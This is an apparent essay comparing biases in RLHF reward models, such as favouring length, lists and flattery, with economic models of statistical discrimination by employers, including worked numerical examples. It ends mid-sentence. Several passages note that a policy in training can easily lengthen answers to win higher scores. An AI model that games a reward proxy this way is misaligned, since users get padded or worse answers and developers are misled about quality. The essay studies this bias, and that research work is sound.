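# Rational Use of Cheap Proxies and the Biases of Reward Models

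## Cheap proxies, employers and reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a user asks about the health benefits of regular exercise. One answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." Another makes the same three points in four times as many words. Better heart health becomes "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality", stronger muscles become "muscular fortification through resistance training", and less stress becomes "notable reductions in cortisol levels". Both answers are correct, but a reward model biased toward length gives the longer one a higher score.

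The pair comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to illustrate that bias. Some of the long version is padding, but it also mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of thirty minutes a day, which some readers would want to know. Length is a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for the quality that matters. It has some real connection with quality, since an answer that includes more information needs more words. Lists, technical vocabulary and agreement with the user can also work as proxies, though their connections with quality may be weaker.

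Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1970s. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can easily see the applicant's race or sex. Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) explained how an unprejudiced employer might still treat applicants differently by group. Their work helps us ask when relying on a cheap proxy is a sensible response to poor information and when it is a mistake.

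### How a reward model is made

Developers use preference data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one an annotator chose. Lambert calls such data a proxy signal. A reward model therefore relies on a proxy for answer quality even if it ignores length and format.

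Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example of such a pair. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer recommends a polite apology and supplies a draft. The rejected one tells the student to plead lack of time and adds that professors have to deal with it. The chosen answer is plainly better, but it is also more than twice as long, and a learner given only this pair cannot tell whether it was chosen for its courtesy, its useful draft or its length. Many thousands of varied pairs can help the learner distinguish the effects of these features, but only to the extent that the features occur separately in the data.

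Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. They then fit the scores to the annotators' choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The probability that an annotator chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

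The sigmoid function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. A score has no meaning by itself because the predictions depend only on differences. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction.

Zeng and colleagues trace the Bradley–Terry formula to discrete-choice models, which researchers first used to describe how people tell sensory stimuli apart and choose between forms of urban transport. In one derivation, a person comparing two options perceives the true value of each plus a random error, and picks the one that seems more valuable. If the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. The derivation treats an annotator's inconsistency as random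 error. A consistent preference for long answers is not random, so the fitting procedure includes it in the score, where it looks the same as quality.

For each pair, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scored two points higher than the other answer, and about 2.13 if it scored two points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

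A hypothetical case shows how a proxy gets into the score. Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two answers is longer, and annotators chose the longer one in 60 of 100 pairs. The best fit then scores the longer answer ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher, because this difference reproduces the 60 percent. The result is the same whether the annotators found more substance in the longer answers, were in a hurry, or liked how long answers looked.

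Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the policy, which is the name for the language model that is to earn high scores. The policy produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the version that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe, the policy maximises

R(x, y) − λ · D,

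where R(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy close to ordinary text. It does not correct the score. Developers also use reward models without this kind of training, for instance to pick the best of several answers or to filter data.

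*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) notes that developers also train models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result directly, as with many problems in mathematics and code. Reward models matter most for explanations, advice and summaries, which no program can simply mark right or wrong and whose quality takes a human a lot of effort to judge.

### Prejudice as a taste, and discrimination without it

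In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste and explained discrimination by the employer's preferences. In his account, a prejudiced employer dislikes dealing with members of some group and will give up money to avoid it, for instance by turning away a productive applicant.

Statistical discrimination does not require such dislike. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) apply the term to decision-makers who use observable traits as a proxy for traits that affect the outcome but that they cannot observe. In most of these models, the employer wants only profit and lacks information. For example, an employer may believe from past experience that young women are more likely than men to leave work, perhaps to raise children. The employer then hesitates to pay for any young woman's training, even if she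 would have stayed for decades.

The two accounts differ in what would happen if employers had a free and perfect test of every applicant's productivity. The statistical discriminator would stop considering the applicant's group, because it would add nothing to the test result. Becker's employer would still discriminate. "Rational" in this literature therefore means only that the employer makes the best guess that the available information permits. It does not mean that the practice is fair, and the woman who would have stayed still loses her chance.

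Phelps and Arrow disagreed about the source of the link between group and productivity. Phelps assumed that the groups differ, either in average productivity or in how well employers can judge individuals. In Arrow's account, the groups start out identical, and employers' expectations can create the difference.

Carried over to reward models, the comparison runs as follows.

| Hiring | Reward modelling |
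|---|---|
| Employer | Reward model |
| Applicant | Answer |
| Productivity | Quality of the answer |
| Noisy test or interview | Content that is hard to read correctly |
| Group trait, such as race or sex | Length or format |

The row on the noisy test is the most important to the argument. An interview gives an employer imperfect evidence of productivity. Similarly, the text of an answer contains evidence of its quality, but assessing that evidence may require checking a proof or knowing some medicine, whereas counting the words is trivial. A rational judge would rely more on length when it is less able to assess the content.

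*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) has already applied the idea to learning systems. In its simulated boat race, each agent was purple or teal and had to find a partner to row with. The researchers varied how closely colour correlated with willingness to row properly, and measured whether the agents they were training chose partners by colour or by conduct. Unlike a reward model, these agents then took part in the race, and their payoff depended on how their partner rowed.

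### Two judges

An employer eventually sees how well a new worker does the job and can revise a mistaken belief. Standard reward model training has no such check, because it involves two judges where the hiring model has one. The annotator reads the answers and forms an impression of their quality, while the reward model receives the annotator's choices and no separate record of quality. A closer parallel in hiring would be a screening agency that learns from a list of the applicants a former manager picked, without ever hearing how any of them performed.

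Annotators can discriminate statistically as well. An annotator with a few minutes to compare two long answers on an unfamiliar subject may reasonably guess that the more detailed one is more thorough. Annotators also have tastes, and some may like bullet points or flattery for their own sake. A reward model has no tastes of its own, so statistical discrimination seems the natural account of its behavior, but it can learn an annotator's tastes through ordinary statistical learning. One could not tell from the resulting scores whether the annotator had been guessing at quality or expressing a taste.

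Annotators' preferences are also unreliable in other ways. According to *Lecture 8*, Lambert's teaching slides for the RLHF Book, preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. For complex material they can also be circular, so that a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce that pattern. The slides add that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are all combined into one number. Preference labels also don't always come from people asked to compare answers. One of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used takes its labels from upvotes on a website for technical questions, and in another a language model writes one answer to be good and one to be bad.

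A reward model may be biased toward length because its annotators overrate length as a sign of quality, or because the model gives length more weight than the annotators' choices support. Excess reliance refers only to the second cause. It is the model's use of a feature minus the use that an optimal predictor would make of it on the same data. A reward model with no excess reliance would still reproduce every systematic error of its annotators, and more data from the same annotators would only make it reproduce those errors more accurately.

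### What the evidence has to answer

For any proxy, we can then ask whether it predicts what it stands in for, whether it is given the right weight, and whether using it is acceptable even if both are true.

Because there are two judges, a proxy can predict the annotator's choice, the quality of the answer, or both. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, start from the view that surface cues in their training data do predict which answer the annotator chose, which leaves open whether the cues predict quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest how several of these links might have arisen, and their suggestions differ on whether the cue predicts quality. Length may go along with comprehensiveness, which would be a reason to trust it. Vague statements may do well because they are harder to show false, in which case the proxy predicts the annotator's failure to notice a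 fault.

A predictive proxy can still be given too much weight. The benchmark is the weight that an ideal judge with the same information would assign, and Phelps's model gives a formula for it in the employer's case. When an employer's belief about a group is false, even perfectly logical use of that belief produces the wrong weight. Economists call this inaccurate statistical discrimination. Reward models can err against long answers as well as in favour of them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer models penalise verbosity.

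The comparison needs more care on whether using a proxy is acceptable. American law can forbid an employer to use a trait or test that predicts performance, partly because of the effect on the people it excludes. A reward model does no wrong to a short answer by scoring it low, but it can affect users, who may have to read padding or may receive a worse answer because it was longer. If hiring law is useful here, it will be for its method of weighing a predictor's usefulness against the harm from using it and asking whether another practice would work as well.

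The comparison between employers and reward models is an analogy, and evidence could show that it fails. The economic models assume a decision-maker who makes the best use of limited information. A neural network adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, and it may come to depend on length because length is easy to extract, regardless of how well it predicts quality. If a reward model relies on length because its evidence about content is poor, better evidence should reduce the bias. If the cause is the way networks learn, better evidence may leave much of the bias in place, and developers would have to change the training. The analogy is also imperfect because applicants cannot change their race to suit an employer, while a policy in training can easily make its answers longer.

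## Phelps's model: how much weight a proxy deserves

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, introduces his theory with a traveller in an unfamiliar town who must choose between eating dinner at the hotel and eating out. A traveller who always eats out, without asking about the restaurants, discriminates against the hotel and sometimes misses a better meal there. Phelps still considers the habit rational if finding out about restaurants costs enough and the traveller believes the hotel is worse at least half the time.

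The argument can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that the hotel is better on a given night, L the average loss from eating out on such a night, and c the cost of finding out. Always eating out loses p × L per night on average. Finding out costs c every night but, if the information is perfect, removes the loss. Inspection is therefore worth its cost only if

p × L > c.

If the hotel is better on 30 percent of nights and missing it is as bad as losing $10, the habit of avoiding it costs $3 a night on average, so an inquiry is worth making only if it costs less than that. Phelps's "half the time" also assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad. If the worst the hotel can serve is a dull meal, while the town's restaurants sometimes cause food poisoning, eating at the hotel may be the better habit even though its food is usually worse.

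An annotator comparing two long answers has a similar choice, but unlike the traveller, an annotator paid a fixed sum per comparison doesn't bear the consequences of a mistake. Skipping the inspection saves the annotator time and leaves the developer with any wrong label, so we should expect annotators to inspect less than developers would like.

### Combining a test score with a group average

Inspection usually gives imperfect information, and Phelps's formal model deals with how to use it. An employer tests each applicant, and the score equals the applicant's true quality plus a random error:

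signal = quality + noise.

The noise averages zero and is unrelated to quality, and both follow normal distributions. The employer also knows the average quality of the applicant's group. The best estimate is then

expected quality = g × signal + (1 − g) × group mean,

where g = quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance).

The formula comes from fitting the straight line that predicts quality from the signal with the smallest average squared error. The slope of that line is the covariance of quality and signal (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the signal (how widely it spreads around its average). Because the noise is unrelated to quality, the covariance equals the quality variance, and the signal's variance is the quality variance plus the noise variance. The slope g is therefore the quality variance divided by that sum. The line must also pass through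 the point where signal and quality both equal the group mean, which gives the second term.

The weight g lies between 0 and 1. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, point out that g is what test designers call reliability, the squared correlation between the score and true quality. With a perfect test, g is 1 and the group has no effect on the estimate, while with a worthless test g is 0 and every applicant's estimate is the group's average.

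Group membership can change the employer's estimate of an applicant in two ways. First, the groups may differ in average quality. If they do, and the test works equally well for both, applicants with the same score get estimates that differ by (1 − g) times the difference between the group means, whatever the score. In Phelps's example, an employer believes that growing up Black is a social disadvantage that lowers qualifications on average. This belief might come from the employer's own experience or from opinions common in the society.

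The other way is through unequal noise. Suppose two groups have the same average quality, 0, and the same quality variance, 1, but the test has a noise variance of 0.25 for one group and 1 for the other. Then g is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. An applicant who scores 1 gets an estimate of 0.8 with the accurate test and 0.5 with the noisy one. For an applicant who scores −1, the estimates are −0.8 and −0.5. The noisy test therefore gives lower estimates to applicants who score above average and higher estimates to those who score below average.

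The second case in Phelps's 1972 paper assumes a wider spread of true quality among Black applicants, which makes a high score from a Black applicant more believable. Fang and Moro present unequal noise as the second case, as is now usual, but in the paper it is only a short variation at the end. Aigner and Cain found Phelps's assumption of a wider spread unappealing because it implies that the test is more reliable for Black applicants, while research on the Scholastic Aptitude Test had found that it predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white ones.

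Noise may be unequal for answers too, since a long technical answer is usually harder to check than a short one. If long and short answers were equally good on average, a rational judge would mark down long answers that look good and mark up long answers that look bad. Because these adjustments can cancel out, an audit that measured only the average effect of length could miss them.

### A worked example with answers

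Suppose long answers have an average quality of 0.5 and short ones 0, with a variance of 1 in each group. A reward model gets a noisy signal of each answer's quality from its content. It compares a short answer whose signal is 1.0 to a long answer whose signal is 0.6.

If the noise variance is 1, g is 0.5, and the estimates are:

- short answer: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50
- long answer: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

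The long answer wins, although its content looked worse. If the noise variance is 0.25, g is 0.8, and the order reverses:

- short answer: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- long answer: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58

Being long is worth 0.25 points in the first comparison and 0.10 in the second. Both comparisons have the same signals and the same average difference between long and short answers. The short answer wins whenever the noise variance is below 0.8.

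Choosing the long answer under heavy noise is rational, but only barely, because given all the information available to the reward model, that answer has about a 52 percent chance of being better. Under light noise, the short answer has about a 64 percent chance of being better, so a judge who follows the formula still makes many mistakes in both cases.

The formula applies even without a judge who reasons about groups. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) proves a version of it for least-squares regression, an ordinary method of fitting a line to data. If the line can use both a noisy feature and group membership, its weight on group membership grows with the noise. Even unlimited data would not remove this effect, because each new example is as noisy as the old ones.

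The assumption that long answers are better on average also needs evidence. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets. This is evidence that longer answers are better only if annotators don't overrate length.

### Does the model describe discrimination at all?

Aigner and Cain objected that Phelps's model contains no economic discrimination between groups, which they define as average pay out of proportion to average productivity. In the model, employers pay each worker their expected productivity. The average signal in a group equals the group's mean productivity, so average pay is g × mean + (1 − g) × mean, which equals that mean. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, notes that this result does not depend on normal distributions. It holds whenever beliefs are correct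 and pay equals expected productivity.

Individuals can still be rated lower than equally good members of another group. If a long answer and a short one both have a true quality of 1, and the noise variance is 1 as in the example, the long one gets an estimate of 0.75 on average and the short one 0.50. Aigner and Cain acknowledged the same effect among workers and called it "profoundly disturbing", though they expected it to shrink as employers learned more. Phelps had ended his paper by insisting that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". The disagreement is partly about which comparison matters. Aigner and Cain compare group averages, while people who lose a job compare themselves with an equally able applicant from another group.

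Their objection also depends on employers hiring everyone and paying each worker the estimate. Borjas and Goldberg, in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, study firms that hire only the applicants who pass a test. In one of their examples, there are four white and four Black applicants, and two in each group are qualified. Two in each group also pass the test, but it is perfect for the white applicants and random for the Black ones, so both white workers hired are qualified and only one of the two Black workers is. Competition then gives white workers higher wages, although the two groups of applicants were equally good.

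Selection matters for reward models because developers often use them to pick the best of several answers. If two groups again have the same average quality, but g is 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other, estimates spread more widely in the first group because its signal is more accurate. About 13 percent of its members get an estimate above 1, against 8 percent of the other group, and about 1.3 percent get one above 2, against 0.2 percent. Stricter selection therefore takes a larger share of the winners from the group that is easier to assess. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch (1996) with the same logic, in which the chance that one group fills every position approaches 1 as the number of candidates per position grows.

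Aigner and Cain offered a variant of their own in which employers dislike risk. Such an employer values an applicant at

expected quality − k × remaining variance,

where k measures the dislike of risk and the remaining variance is the uncertainty about quality after the test, equal to quality variance × (1 − g). With a quality variance of 1, the remaining variance is 0.2 if g is 0.8 and 0.5 if g is 0.5. If k is 0.5, the employer deducts 0.10 from everyone in one group and 0.25 from everyone in the other. The group with the noisier test now earns less on average for the same ability, which is economic discrimination by Aigner and Cain's definition.

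They doubted that this explained much of the pay gap they observed between Black and white workers with the same schooling, which was perhaps 10 to 30 percent. Large firms can spread the risk over many workers, and employers who mind risk less can bid up the wages of the underpaid group. A large deduction would also make it profitable to develop a better test. The variant has limited use for reward models because a standard reward model outputs one score, with no separate deduction for uncertainty. A dislike of risk would have to come from the annotators or from a penalty that developers add.

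### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

So far we have assumed that the judge's belief about each group is correct. Aigner and Cain thought that false beliefs could not last in a competitive market, because an employer who wrongly believed white workers to be more productive would overpay them and lose business to better-informed rivals. They found false beliefs an even less convincing explanation of discrimination than Becker's, in which a prejudiced employer loses money but gets some satisfaction in return.

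Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) take false beliefs more seriously in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*. Beliefs can be wrong because people overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are, and because employers often get little feedback on their decisions, particularly about people they never hired. Of 105 papers testing for discrimination in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018, 49 tested whether it came from taste or statistical inference, but only seven tested for inaccurate beliefs.

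Their main point is that unequal treatment by itself does not identify its cause. Suppose we observe that an employer hires men with a test score of at least 1.0 and women with a score of at least 1.5. For men, the employer believes that the mean is 0 and that g is 0.5, and hires anyone with an expected quality of 0.5 or more. At least three explanations fit the higher bar for women:

- The employer believes that women's average quality is −0.5.
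- The employer believes that the test is noisier for women, with a noise variance of 2 instead of 1.
- The employer has the same beliefs about both sexes but dislikes hiring women, and demands an expected quality of 0.75 from them.

Combinations of these explanations also fit the hiring decisions. The decisions would look the same whether the beliefs in the first two explanations were true or false.

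Researchers often try to settle the question by measuring how productive the groups are. That works only if they can assume the employer's beliefs are accurate. Suppose the employer in the example believes that women average −0.5, but the true figure is −0.2. A researcher who assumes accurate beliefs will calculate that the employer demands an expected quality of 0.65 from women and 0.5 from men, and will report a prejudice that does not exist. Productivity data can sometimes rule out accurate statistical discrimination, but cannot distinguish a false belief from a taste for discrimination.

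Bohren and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an experiment. They had 589 online workers answer 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 participants acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 workers' profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave age, sex, country and details such as a favourite film, but nothing about performance. Employers earned more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly.

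| | Indian workers | American workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage offer (cents) | 32.85 | 30.71 |
| Correct answers, as employers believed | 34.80 | 32.08 |
| Correct answers, in fact | 36.36 | 37.01 |

Employers offered Americans about two cents less, although Americans did at least as well on the questions. The employers mistakenly believed that Americans had answered 2.72 fewer questions correctly, which was enough to explain the whole difference in pay. Comparing wages only with actual performance would suggest a prejudice against Americans. After learning the true averages and seeing ten more profiles, the employers moved their offers toward what actual performance justified.

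The study proposes three ways to find the source of discrimination. Its experiment used two of them, asking people what they believe and correcting those beliefs to see whether their behaviour changes. The third is to give people more signals of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. As information accumulates, beliefs about the group matter less, while a taste keeps its full effect. This method separates taste from belief but does not show whether the belief was accurate.

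The same ambiguity affects reward models. Suppose an audit finds that a reward model gives long answers an extra 0.25 points. That is the right amount if long answers are better by 0.5 on average and the noise variance is 1. If the noise variance is 0.25, the right amount is only 0.10. Developers cannot query a reward model for its estimate of how much better long answers are, but they have an advantage over economists because they can inspect its training data and change the answers it scores.

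### Two predictions for reward models

If reward models use length the way the employer in Phelps's model uses group membership, they should give length less weight as content becomes easier to assess. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which long answers are better by 0.5 on average.

| Noise variance | Weight on content (g) | Advantage of a long answer over an equally good short one | Average score gap between all long and all short answers |
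|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column shows that the overall link between length and score does not change as the noise falls. Even a perfect judge gives long answers higher scores on average, because in this example they are better. The predicted decline appears only in comparisons between answers of equal quality, so a researcher testing for it needs a measure of quality that is better than the reward model's own signal.

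Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, solved the same problem for the labour market. They reasoned that employers know a young worker's education from the start and learn about productivity over the years. Their survey data on young American men included facts that employers could not easily see, such as scores on an armed forces aptitude test. When they included these facts in the analysis, the effect of education on wages fell as workers gained experience, and the effect of the test scores rose. Without such facts in the analysis, the effect of education need not fall, because later performance confirms on average what education had suggested. The pattern supports the view that employers statistically discriminate by education. They found little evidence of statistical discrimination by race in wages, and they did not study hiring.

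The other prediction is that the weight on length should match what length adds to the best available prediction once the reward model has used everything it can learn from the content. Any weight beyond that is excess reliance, which Phelps's account does not explain.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimates the size of the effect in people's own ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, after adjustment for the model that wrote them and their position on the screen, each additional standard deviation of length went with a rating 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings went with 1.93 more points. Length had the strongest association of any feature in the study. Some of that association may reflect better content, since even the same model's longer answers can be more complete, so 5.56 points probably overstates what length adds once content is known. A reward model that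 gave length an even larger effect on the same answers would be hard to defend as a faithful copy of human judgement.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human preference data after swapping the chosen and rejected labels in some of the pairs. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of the labels swapped. This rise does not confirm the prediction about noise, because the experiment added noise to the labels and left the content as easy to assess as before. When half of the labels are swapped at random, neither length nor anything else predicts which answer is labeled "chosen", so an ideal predictor would give every answer the same score. Phelps's formula gives no reason for length to matter in that case. A correlation also does not measure the size of the score differences. If training on random labels leaves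 all scores nearly equal, the tiny differences that remain can still follow length closely. To compare a reward model with the ideal judge, researchers need to measure how much length changes the score and whether that change improves the model's predictions.

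## Arrow's model: costly checks and beliefs that change behaviour

In Phelps's model, workers arrive with fixed skills, which the employer estimates well or badly, so the employer's belief about a group doesn't affect how skilled the group's workers are. In Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971), workers decide whether to acquire a skill, and their decision depends on how they expect employers to treat them. Economists usually cite the 1973 version.

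Fang and Moro say the theory requires that employers can see a worker's race at no cost, must pay to find out whether the worker is skilled, and start with a belief about how common the skill is in each group.

### What a costly test does to wages

Arrow's firms have unskilled jobs, which anyone can do, and skilled jobs. A firm that puts a worker in a skilled job pays r to test the worker and pays the skilled wage only if the worker passes. Let p be the share of the worker's group that the firm believes to be skilled. The firm spends r on every worker it tests but earns something back on only a share p of them. Arrow argued that competition between firms drives the average profit to zero, so that

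r = p × (value of skilled work − wage), or wage = value − r / p.

Suppose skilled work is worth 100 and the test costs 20. If p is 0.8, the firm runs 1.25 tests for each skilled worker it finds, at a cost of 25, and can pay a wage of 75. If p is 0.4, it runs 2.5 tests, at a cost of 50, and can pay only 50. Two equally skilled workers from different groups can therefore pass the same test and earn 75 and 50.

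Group membership matters in this example even though the test makes no mistakes, because the workers who pass bear the cost of testing those in their group who fail. In Phelps's model, a perfect test makes group membership irrelevant.

### How the belief comes true

A worker acquires the skill if it costs less than the extra pay it brings. Suppose unskilled work pays 30. The skill then brings an extra 45 to workers in the group with p = 0.8 and an extra 20 to workers in the group with p = 0.4. Suppose the groups start out identical. In each, 40 percent of workers can acquire the skill at a cost of 10, another 40 percent at 35, and the rest at 60.

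When the skill brings 45, the 80 percent of the group with a cost of 10 or 35 acquire it. When it brings 20, only the 40 percent with a cost of 10 do. Employers who check the figures find that their beliefs about both groups were right.

Both beliefs are also stable under small errors. If employers came to think that only 70 percent of the favoured group was skilled, the wage would fall to about 71, but the same 80 percent would still train, and employers would correct their mistake through experience. The tipping point is a belief of about 57 percent, at which the skilled wage is 65 and workers with a cost of 35 have nothing to gain from training. If employers' belief falls below that, these workers stop training and the skilled share drops to 40 percent.

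A cheaper test can stop a pessimistic belief from confirming itself. If r is 10 instead of 20, firms that believe p to be 0.4 can pay 75, and at that wage 80 percent of the group trains. The belief is then false, and employers who learn from experience will abandon it.

Fang and Moro point out a flaw in Arrow's set-up. An unskilled worker who takes a skilled job fails the test and earns nothing, while an unskilled job pays a positive wage. No unskilled worker should therefore accept a skilled job. If none did, every candidate for skilled work would be skilled, and employers would have no reason to consider race.

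### Identical groups, different standards

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, avoid this problem by assuming equal pay for equal work. In their model, employers discriminate when deciding whom to promote. Unequal pay for the same job flagrantly violates American employment law and is fairly easy to detect, whereas bias in promotion is harder to see.

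Each worker decides whether to make a costly investment, such as working hard at school, that qualifies them for a better job. The employer cannot see the investment but sees a test score θ between 0 and 1. High scores are more common among qualified workers. If the employer believes that a share p of the group is qualified, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a worker with score θ is qualified:

P(qualified | θ) = p · f_q(θ) / [p · f_q(θ) + (1 − p) · f_u(θ)].

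Here f_q(θ) and f_u(θ) measure how common the score is among qualified and unqualified workers. The employer gains x_q by promoting a qualified worker and loses x_u by promoting an unqualified one. Promotion pays if

f_q(θ) / f_u(θ) ≥ [(1 − p) / p] · [x_u / x_q].

The right-hand side rises as p falls, so the lowest score employers accept, s, is higher for a group they believe is less qualified.

Workers then decide whether to invest. If promotion is worth ω to a worker, the benefit of investing is

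ω · [F_u(s) − F_q(s)],

where F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the shares of unqualified and qualified workers who score below s. The benefit is zero when the standard is so low that everyone passes or so high that nobody does, and it peaks somewhere between. Workers invest if their cost is below the benefit. The employer's belief is in equilibrium if the standard it leads to makes exactly a share p of the group invest.

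Coate and Loury illustrate the model with a test whose results can be conclusive or ambiguous. Suppose qualified workers get a clear pass 40 percent of the time and an ambiguous result otherwise, while unqualified workers get an ambiguous result 30 percent of the time and a clear fail otherwise. Promotion is worth 100 to a worker, and investment costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The employer gains 10 from promoting a qualified worker and loses 20 from promoting an unqualified one. Two different beliefs about the same kind of group then come true:

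| | Employers expect 70 percent to be qualified | Employers expect 40 percent to be qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker with an ambiguous result is qualified | 82% | 57% |
| Expected gain from promoting that worker | 4.7 | −2.9 |
| Results that lead to promotion | Clear pass or ambiguous | Clear pass only |
| Benefit of investing | 70 | 40 |
| Share of workers who invest | 70% | 40% |
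| Share of workers promoted | 79% | 16% |

The gap in promotions is far wider than the gap in qualifications because qualified workers from the distrusted group are not promoted whenever their result is ambiguous, which happens 60 percent of the time.

Employers also lose, earning an average of 5.2 per worker from the trusted group but only 1.6 from the other. Coate and Loury prove that, in general in their model, both employers and workers do better when employers hold the more optimistic of two self-fulfilling beliefs. Discrimination persists because nobody can change it alone. A worker who invests improves the whole group's reputation slightly but gets almost none of that benefit. An employer who relaxes the standard for a distrusted group will not affect its members' investment, because they invest before they know which employer they will meet.

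Laboratory evidence suggests that such beliefs are hard to shift. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) induced statistical discrimination in an experiment where participants played firms and workers, then subsidised firms for hiring from the group they had been avoiding. The subsidy nearly eliminated discrimination while it lasted. When it ended, discrimination returned to its initial level, although the effects of long subsidies persisted somewhat longer. The experimenters also asked participants about their beliefs, and attribute the relapse partly to how slowly those beliefs changed.

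Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, object that the two groups in such models do not affect each other. If the distrusted group escaped its bad reputation, the other group would lose nothing, so the models cannot explain why dominant groups have fought to exclude others from well-paid work, as under apartheid. In their own model, firms need both skilled and unskilled labour. When more members of one group qualify, skilled labour becomes less scarce and members of the other group have less reason to invest in skills. The groups can then end up unequal, to the dominant group's benefit, even if the economy has only one equilibrium in which the groups behave alike.

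### When the judge chooses what to examine

Competition also matters in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022), which combines Arrow's idea with Phelps's. Phelps assumed that employers can assess some groups more accurately than others. In Echenique and Li's model, the employer instead chooses what to find out, and learning more costs more. Economists call this rational inattention.

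The employer must promote either Michael or Wendy. Each has an 80 percent chance of being productive after working hard and a 60 percent chance otherwise. In the paper's numerical example, Michael works hard, Wendy does not, and attention has a moderate cost. The employer then examines them as follows.

| | Michael is more productive | They are equally productive | Wendy is more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
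| How often this happens | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| Chance that Michael is promoted | 98% | 74% | 9% |

The employer looks mainly for signs that Wendy is better and spends little effort on telling a tie from a win for Michael. This is efficient, since the promoted worker is productive 90 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent if information were free. But Wendy usually loses the ties, so she gains less from working hard. Hard work raises Michael's chance of promotion by almost 10 percentage points and hers by about 6.5. (The paper prints 8.1 for Wendy, but its formula gives 6.5.) If each of them needs an increase between these two figures to make hard work worthwhile, Michael works hard and Wendy does not, as the employer expected.

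This pattern arises only when attention is moderately difficult for the employer. If attention is nearly effortless, the employer rewards both workers for their results and both work hard. If it is very difficult, neither worker has much reason to work hard. Making attention easier can therefore increase or reduce discrimination, depending on how difficult it was before. Echenique and Li suggest that this may help explain why training that tells managers to slow down and deliberate has had mixed results. They also show that the unequal arrangement can be the most profitable one for the employer, whereas in Coate and Loury's model everyone would gain from escaping it. Echenique and Li's result relies on the two workers competing for one promotion.

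An annotator choosing between a long answer and a short one is in a similar position to this employer. If long answers are usually better, the annotator can save time by checking only whether the short one is clearly better and otherwise picking the long one. If annotators behaved as in the table, with the long answer in Michael's place, they would choose the long answer 74 percent of the time when the two were equally good. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the long answer higher by ln(74/26), or about 1.05 points.

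More careful annotation would reduce this bias less than we might expect. According to the paper's formula, if the workers' effort stays the same, the 74 percent falls only to about 73 percent as the cost of attention approaches zero. The employer gets better at spotting the more productive worker but has no reason to break ties evenly, since either choice is equally profitable. If attention costs more than about three times as much as in the example, the employer stops examining anyone and always promotes Michael, just as an annotator in the same position would always pick the longer answer without reading either one.

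### When those judged can change the proxy

The length of an answer is easy to change, unlike a worker's race. Length is in this way like the keywords on a web page, which the owner can change to rank higher in search results.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight a judge should give to such data. Each person being judged has a natural level of some observable trait, which is what the judge wants to know, and an ability to inflate it. The judge sees only

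x = natural level + m · β · gaming ability,

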